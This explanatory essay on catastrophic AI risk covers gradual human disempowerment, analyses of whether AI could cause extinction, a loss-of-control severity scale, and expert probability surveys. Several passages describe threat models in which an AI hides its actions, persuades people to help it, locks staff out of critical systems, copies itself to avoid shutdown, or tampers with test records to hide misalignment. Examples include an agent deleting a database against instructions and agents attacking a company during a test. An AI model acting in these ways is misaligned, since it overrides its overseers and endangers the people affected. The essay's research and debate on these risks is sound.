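Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 10%. If the spending directed by people grows by 2% a year and the spending directed by AI grows by 20%, people's spending will be 81% higher after 30 years, but their share of the total will have fallen to about 6%. That is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like prosperity. But some things, such as land, are in fixed supply. If the price of land rose as much as the whole economy, about 25-fold, people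 could afford only 7% as much land as before. If the same thing happened to food and energy, disempowerment would be absolute, because people would struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy was very rich.

Governments could become less responsive in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to give them a say. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they began.

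In the past, an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlive its human followers. People would also have less time to learn to resist manipulation than they had with spam and online propaganda, which they learned to recognise slowly.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use one of these institutions to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, they argue that people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

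In this account, institutions could stop serving people even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not prevent this. A gradual loss of influence could also make a sudden takeover easier, since a misaligned system would face less resistance if AI already ran the factories and police.

Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk is also gradual, but it ends in a collapse. Many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has ruined public debate, and household devices have become tools for attacking power grids. Each of these problems might be manageable alone, but together they leave too little trust, money and working infrastructure to deal with the next emergency. On this view,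 reducing today's harms from AI also reduces existential risk.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics tend to organise, and may start before the harm arrives because they expect it. Jedlička thinks the resulting conflicts could slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI, but could also cause serious disruption.

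The prospect of resistance is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, but how strongly it counts against permanent disempowerment depends on when people resist. A strike works while an employer needs the strikers, so opposition would be most effective early, when the loss of influence was hardest to see. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams win business while their human members increasingly defer to the AI, people might keep their jobs long after losing much of their influence.

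*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegating tasks to AI does not by itself disempower people. A city that lets AI run its buses keeps control as long as it can inspect the decisions, change the rules and replace the system. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to do these things for society as a whole. Nobody has observed permanent disempowerment, and it might be hard to recognise while it was happening.

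### Whether AI could kill everyone

Human extinction would require much more than disempowerment, because people live almost everywhere and a few survivors may be enough to continue the species. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a three-person team led by RAND scientist Michael Vermeer examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

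In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports the team's conclusion that a nuclear attack by an AI would be an immense catastrophe but probably wouldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people are too spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. Fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

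The team did regard disease as a plausible extinction threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they realised what was happening. An AI would have to reach them in some other way.

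The team found that climate change from more carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange this geoengineering without international monitors stopping it.

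Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- an objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed

Current models can hide some of their actions in tests, but they depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. An AI that killed everyone would therefore destroy itself, so it would have reason to wait. More automation would weaken this protection. The team found extinction "very hard" but not impossible, and thought someone might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. According to The Sociable, the team still expected considerable devastation, even without extinction, if an AI had instructions to cause it and enough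 access to critical systems.

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team had tested each method by itself and given no reason why an advanced AI would use only these three. More importantly, it argued that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was roughly 0.01% of the population, equivalent to about a million people worldwide today. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

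This weakens Vermeer's result considerably. Isolated communities, a serious obstacle to an attack that lasts months, would be less of an obstacle to a system that rules the world for centuries. Such a system could also meet the other requirements gradually, for example by ordering people to build the robots that would replace them.

The comparison with Rotterdam is less convincing as an estimate of how easily people would surrender. Germany had already invaded, and it had soldiers and officials to run the country after the surrender. An AI would need some equivalent. Rotterdam also shows why the lack of outside help matters, since Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later. One reader of the Observatory's reply complained that RAND's critics should name at least one workable strategy. The Observatory can fairly answer that nobody can predict the plans of something much cleverer,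 but the same answer could be used to defend any claim about a superintelligence, however far-fetched.

An AI that had taken control might have no reason to kill the people who remained. Keeping them alive might take only a tiny part of a superintelligence's resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough for it to do so. If it had no concern for them, people could die as a side effect of some other project, as many animals have when humans cleared forests for farms. Vermeer's team says its scenarios could not happen by accident, which is reasonable for the three methods it considered but does not cover a superintelligence that used up the land and energy people need to survive without wishing to kill anyone.

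### From nuisance to extinction

Loss of control could also do far less damage than this. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI escaping control. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They graded these 12 by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

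| Grade | What it covers | Concrete scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 | A coding agent wipes a company's database after instructions to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain | 8 | An AI locks staff out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline |
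| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | 4 | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a US government threshold for national emergencies, adjusted for inflation. The eight scenarios in the middle include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. None of the 12 scenarios was mild enough to count as a deviation, so Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers generally use "loss of control" only for events worse than anything AI has yet caused.

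The scale runs from 0 to 100 and is logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the cost by equal amounts. For a cost of *D* dollars, the score is:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A disaster that cost $1 trillion would score 81 on the scale and extinction would score 100, even though the scale puts the cost of extinction at $550 trillion, 550 times as much. That figure is probably too low. It comes to about $69,000 for each person alive, whereas US agencies routinely value preventing one American death at more than $10 million. Stix and colleagues describe the scale's upper boundary as illustrative.

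Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, but the counts don't measure probability, so a third of real failures would not necessarily end that way. The harm from extinction is also easier to estimate than the harm from a vague collapse of trust, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of extinction scenarios.

They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so a scenario's two scores are always equal. The grading therefore cannot represent an event that is mild at first but permanent. Relative disempowerment fits that description well, but Stix and colleagues left it out of their study because it is so uncertain. A measure based on economic losses might count it as an improvement, because the economy could boom while people lost control of it. The grading is most useful for mid-range disasters, which are serious enough to need an emergency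 plan but limited enough for one to help.

### Why extinction counts for so much

Parfit held that killing the last 1% of humanity would be worse than killing the first 99%. His conclusion depends on counting the people who could live later. If only deaths counted, it would clearly be wrong, because with eight billion people alive, the first 99% is 7.92 billion people and the last 1% is 80 million. But on Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the last 80 million deaths would also prevent about 125 million times as many lives from beginning.

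Parfit's distinction also depends on the survivors being able to rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is extremely unlikely. That would support the distinction for a nuclear war, after which nothing would actively prevent the survivors from rebuilding. But an AI that had taken over might prevent it. If the AI remained in charge, 80 million survivors could lose nearly everything that Parfit thought survival would preserve.

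A common objection is that nobody suffers a loss by never being born. On this view, people have a duty to make lives go well but no duty to create more of them, so extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people who died and for no one else. The view is attractive when applied to a couple deciding whether to have a child, but Parfit showed that it has implications most people find hard to accept. Suppose a decision to bury toxic waste carelessly changes, over centuries, who meets whom and therefore which people are born. The people it poisons would not otherwise have existed, so if an act is wrong only when it leaves some particular person worse off, the decision wrongs none of them. Even if that conclusion is rejected, it does not follow that an empty future is as bad as Parfit thought.

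Others accept that future people matter but doubt that there will be so many. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every century, humanity would survive nine more full centuries on average (0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>3</sup> and so on). At Bostrom's rate of about a billion lives per century, that is nine billion future lives, roughly as many as are alive now. Including them would about double the number of lives at stake, whereas including 10<sup>16</sup> would multiply it by more than a million. The larger figure would require the risk of extinction to fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through the present period.

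The future might also be bad. Grey and Segerie describe "suffering risks", in which future civilisations create enormous numbers of artificial minds that suffer. Someone who thought this likely enough could regard humanity's survival as a gamble. Other reasons to fear extinction have little to do with the number of lives at stake. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if they knew humanity was about to end.

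The case for taking AI risk seriously can do without future generations altogether. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is:

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

If unaligned AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century, the expected death toll is 80 million in a population of 8 billion. That is about the death toll of the Second World War. Spread over a century, it comes to 800,000 deaths a year, more than malaria causes and fewer than road crashes cause, and governments spend heavily on both. The figure is an average over possible outcomes, in most of which nobody dies, and it is only as reliable as the 1% estimate. It also counts only extinction, so someone who gave permanent disempowerment a 5% chance, and thought one in five such cases would end with everyone dead, would arrive at the same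 80 million.

The calculation does not determine how much people should give up to reduce the risk. Vermeer supports research on AI safety but opposes halting AI development, because people also care about its benefits. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, saving four million lives on average, but would also postpone medical advances that would have saved five million. For someone who counts only people alive today, the delay would lose more lives than it saves, but giving even modest weight to future generations would reverse that result.

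## How probable experts think it is

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. In a 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures, and superforecasters give much lower ones. It may take decades to find out who was right, so it matters who answered and exactly what they were asked.

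### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and proven forecasters who answer new questions every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panelists estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate probabilities for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

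| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the experts' median answers, rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures first.

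Neither row is an overall forecast, which would also depend on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The panel's earlier question about these scenarios asked panelists to predict which one their fellow panelists would choose in 2030 as the closest to reality, not how likely each was. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but an expert could expect that and still be almost sure that the scenario would not happen. The institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

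The panel's opinion has been moving toward the higher figures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before May 2026.

The panel also estimated the chance of an equally large catastrophe from any cause. For the rapid future, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, so AI accounts for about two thirds of the total. In the slow future, AI's share is about 30%, so the 2% estimate for AI implies a total of about 7%. That leaves roughly 5% for all other causes in both futures. Medians do not strictly combine this way, but the results suggest that experts expect rapid AI to add to other risks without reducing them much. Some panelists objected to separating AI from other causes because they thought it was becoming part of every route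 to catastrophe.

The question covers more than unaligned AI, and would also count a plague that terrorists design with an obedient AI. Another LEAP question covered the loss of democracy, a harm that need not kill anyone. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

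### Smaller disasters and cybercrime

The median expert gave a 62% chance that a much smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, will happen by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance of such an event by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5 = 31% for experts and 0.70 × 0.5 = 35% for superforecasters).

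Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash could meet it. Even so, the superforecasters' answer shows that they expect AI to cause harmful accidents, although they doubt that one will grow into a catastrophe or that AI will end civilisation.

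The cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check in the next few years. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI more than doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one in four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Panelists who forecast high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change, and many expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive fraud.

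Even the rapid forecast implies that reported losses from cybercrime will grow more slowly than they have recently. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. To reach $70 billion by 2031, they would have to grow by about 22% a year, and to reach $46 billion, by about 14%. If they keep growing at their recent rate, they will pass $80 billion in 2031.

### Superforecasters and specialists in 2022

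LEAP grew out of earlier work by the same institute. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists in various dangers made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The medians for AI specialists were 12% and 3%. Individual forecasts varied even more. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

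Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economies that were settled within a few years. Their record on AI progress is less impressive. In the tournament, they and the specialists both gave less than a 10% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025. The specialists were somewhat closer, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to be wary of low risk estimates that depend on slow progress, though someone can predict AI progress poorly and still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

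### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the best-known survey of the field. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance.

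Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the point of view of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. About one in seven of those invited took part, so this bias could be large.

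In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the survey used four versions of the question and asked every respondent about the subject in two different ways. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the wording of one question. It does not answer Dietterich's objection, because varying the questions does not account for people who refused to take the survey at all.

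O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They argue that the method treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London (UCL) instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. A researcher then sorted the answers into categories by hand.

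Only 3.4% of answers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of researchers named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

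The 3.4% excludes some closely related worries: 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about human disempowerment. Each answer could be placed in up to three categories, so these figures may overlap, and at most 8.4% of answers raised any of these concerns. That upper limit is more than double the 3.4%, but still a small minority. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people wrote about controlling advanced AI than about extinction.

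The two surveys are compatible, since a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL result is therefore strong evidence that extinction is not researchers' main worry, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is. The UCL survey also had a response rate of only 7.6%, about half that of the survey it criticises, and its answers date from two years before the break-ins of 2026.

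### People who work on AI safety

People who work on the subject professionally give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

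The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. One respondent expected most of the danger of extinction to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like those alive today no longer existed.

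People who think the risk is negligible rarely attend such a summit, and some readers of the results complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views. Yet when asked where their field should put more resources, participants most favoured work to stop people using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected human-level AI soon leaned towards putting in more.

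### Warnings in the autumn of 2026

Several researchers from leading companies gave public warnings within weeks of each other. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on 8 September that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior figures tone this down for the press. Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe and gave no probability. Days later, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

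Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI alignment researcher, gave no figure but now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In October, Alexander Turner, who had worked on the mathematics of shutdown and later at Google DeepMind, told a summit in India that there was a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, and added that it "depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*).

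These estimates are far above the panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert gives only a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives at least twice that chance of everyone dying in less than half the time. Researchers inside these companies may know about models that outsiders have not seen, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously. But the researchers who speak out are the worried ones, and knowing how a model was trained gives limited insight into whether governments would contain it. LeCun, whose technical standing is as high as theirs, said in the same autumn that he had "zero concerns" about extinction.

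### Whether to slow down

Other surveys have asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a September survey of US national security professionals, found that most thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the September survey.

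Neither result gives a probability. One researcher might want to slow AI down over a 1% chance of extinction, while another might accept a 10% chance because of what AI could do for medicine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the LEAP panel forecasts a ten-year increase in life expectancy if progress is rapid. Some people also want a slowdown mainly to protect jobs.

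The American public is at least as cautious. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is hard to reconcile with the LEAP survey, in which the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of an event with 50 deaths. The YouGov question had no deadline, and the two surveys questioned different people. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give, and few people who choose it have a number in mind.

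### Why the numbers diverge

Part of the disagreement disappears when the questions stand side by side.

| Who answered | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers (median) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
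| LEAP experts (median) | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI safety leaders (median) | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |
| Turner | 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | About 33% |

The same person can consistently give several of these answers. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 35% and thinks that one takeover in four would end in human extinction. Their p(doom) is 35% if "doom" includes disempowerment and about 9% if it means only extinction. The gaps between the probabilities of other events are just as large. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction.

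Superforecasters and AI specialists answered the same question, so differences in the events surveys ask about cannot explain the gap between their estimates. Those differences also cannot explain some odd results within surveys. The version of AI Impacts' question that produced a median of 10% asked about extinction or disempowerment because humans could not control advanced AI. Other respondents gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. The first probability cannot be higher than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Respondents probably gave the higher figure because describing a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

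The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who stated the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. It is unclear which format gives better estimates. People answering in percentages may pick 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely", but seeing examples of rare events may push people towards tiny numbers. AI Impacts asked for percentages in all four versions of its question, so the agreement between the results cannot rule out this effect.

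Results also depend on who is surveyed, partly because some experts know the arguments better than others. In one survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried participants knew the least about such ideas. They might worry more if they understood the argument, or they may know little about it because they were already unworried, since people who find an argument silly on first hearing tend not to study it.

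These estimates rest on intuition, so two people can agree on every published fact about AI and still give probabilities that differ a hundredfold. Averaging thousands of people's estimates smooths out the effect of passing moods, such as those that moved Carlsmith's estimate, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share.

### What eight weeks of argument did not settle

If the gap came from ignorance or haste, a long discussion between well-informed people should narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were specialists concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read, talked and looked for questions that their disagreement depended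 on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups' forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not why they changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the concerned group had put first in its own summary.

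The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

There is a mathematical reason why a sceptic cannot expect much from any single event. Let *D* be the catastrophe and *E* the warning sign. A consistent person's probability for *D* is at least the part of it that runs through *E*:

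$$P(D) \geq P(E)\,P(D \mid E)$$

A sceptic who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.12% and that of the warning sign at 5% can therefore raise their estimate of the catastrophe to at most 2.4% after seeing the sign (0.0012 ÷ 0.05). If the sign would raise their estimate further than that, their current estimate should already be higher. Only a warning that the sceptic thought nearly impossible could bring the two groups into agreement by itself.

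Despite their different headline estimates, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Their estimates were also closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

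After the discussion, participants also still disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction seemed very unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans reached their continents. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, and said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory.

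It is sensible to distrust long arguments about the future, since most turn out to be wrong. But the assumption that change is slow is also a theory, and the mathematics Olympiad shows how it can fail. The sceptics asked for demonstrations, and the attacks and escapes of 2026 are evidence of that kind, although no AI has yet copied itself and stayed beyond people's reach. Nobody has reported how far these events have changed the views of the original 22 participants.

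The collaboration is better evidence of why people disagree than of how common each opinion is. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. Social ties may also have contributed to the stalemate. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

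### Alternatives to a single number

Even some people at the pessimistic end dislike p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that the number mixes two opinions that call for opposite responses. Suppose two people say 40%. One thinks a halt to frontier development would reduce the risk to 2% but doubts that governments will agree to it. The other thinks a halt would only reduce it to 35%. The first has a strong reason to campaign for a halt, while the second has hardly any. If listeners mistake the first view for the second, the high number may discourage them from supporting a halt that could reduce the risk.

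One remedy is to ask for probabilities with and without a particular policy. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a related method, the conditional tree, in which experts estimate the risk after each possible answer to an earlier question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an evaluator finds a self-copying AI by 2030. If that happens, they put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, and if not, at 2.5%. Their overall estimate is:

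$$0.20 \times 15\% + 0.80 \times 2.5\% = 5\%$$

Another forecaster might also say 5% but give the same figure whether or not the finding occurs, which means they do not regard it as a warning. A tree shows that difference, and in 2030 each forecaster can use it to update their estimate. The method still depends on someone having thought of the right questions.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main difficulty with AI is that analysts have not yet imagined many of the events that ought to have a probability. People also tend to assume that the worst disaster they have seen is the worst that can happen. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups then repeat the process so that they consider more and more disasters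 that no one had imagined before.

The US government already makes insurers do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the instructions specify the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Each insurer has to estimate what it would lose. Carpenter and colleagues describe the total loss up to a time *t* with a standard model from insurance:

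$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the loss from each. Suppose the writers produce three scenarios. In the first, an AI error blacks out a region, with a 2% chance each year and a loss of $40 billion. In the second, an AI-written virus shuts down hospitals and ports, with a 0.5% chance and a loss of $200 billion. In the third, AI advice leads to an engineered pandemic, with a 0.05% chance and a loss of $10 trillion. The expected annual losses are $0.8 billion, $1 billion and $5 billion, a total of $6.8 billion, and the least likely scenario contributes the most. An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would be zero.

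The procedure can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a full story has to include how the system got access, why nobody noticed and what stopped the repairs, and an underwriter can doubt each part. "AI causes a disaster" is easy to believe without those details. Keeping the two teams separate should help, because writers may come to believe their own stories. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep uncertainty would remain. Insurers know what a blackout costs and have some idea how often grids fail, but for an AI takeover they would have to rely on the same intuitions as everyone else.

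## Links with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks and unaligned AI can each make the other more dangerous. AI now finds flaws in software, and in some of the mathematics behind encryption, faster than organisations can repair them. An unaligned system could use such flaws to gain money, computing power and access. Someone who steals a capable model can also run it without its developer's safeguards, and tampering with test records can hide misalignment. The clearest case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. No cyberattack has yet caused mass deaths, so there is little evidence that this route could lead to a global catastrophe.

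### Why repairs fall behind

Software makers fix security flaws by releasing updates, or patches, which users then have to install. AI can search code for flaws at any hour, but people still have to test each patch and schedule any restarts it requires. Suppose a company learns of 100 flaws a month and can fix 120. If AI triples the number found to 300, the backlog grows by 180 a month and reaches 2,160 after a year. Meanwhile, attackers with similar AI can look for the same flaws.

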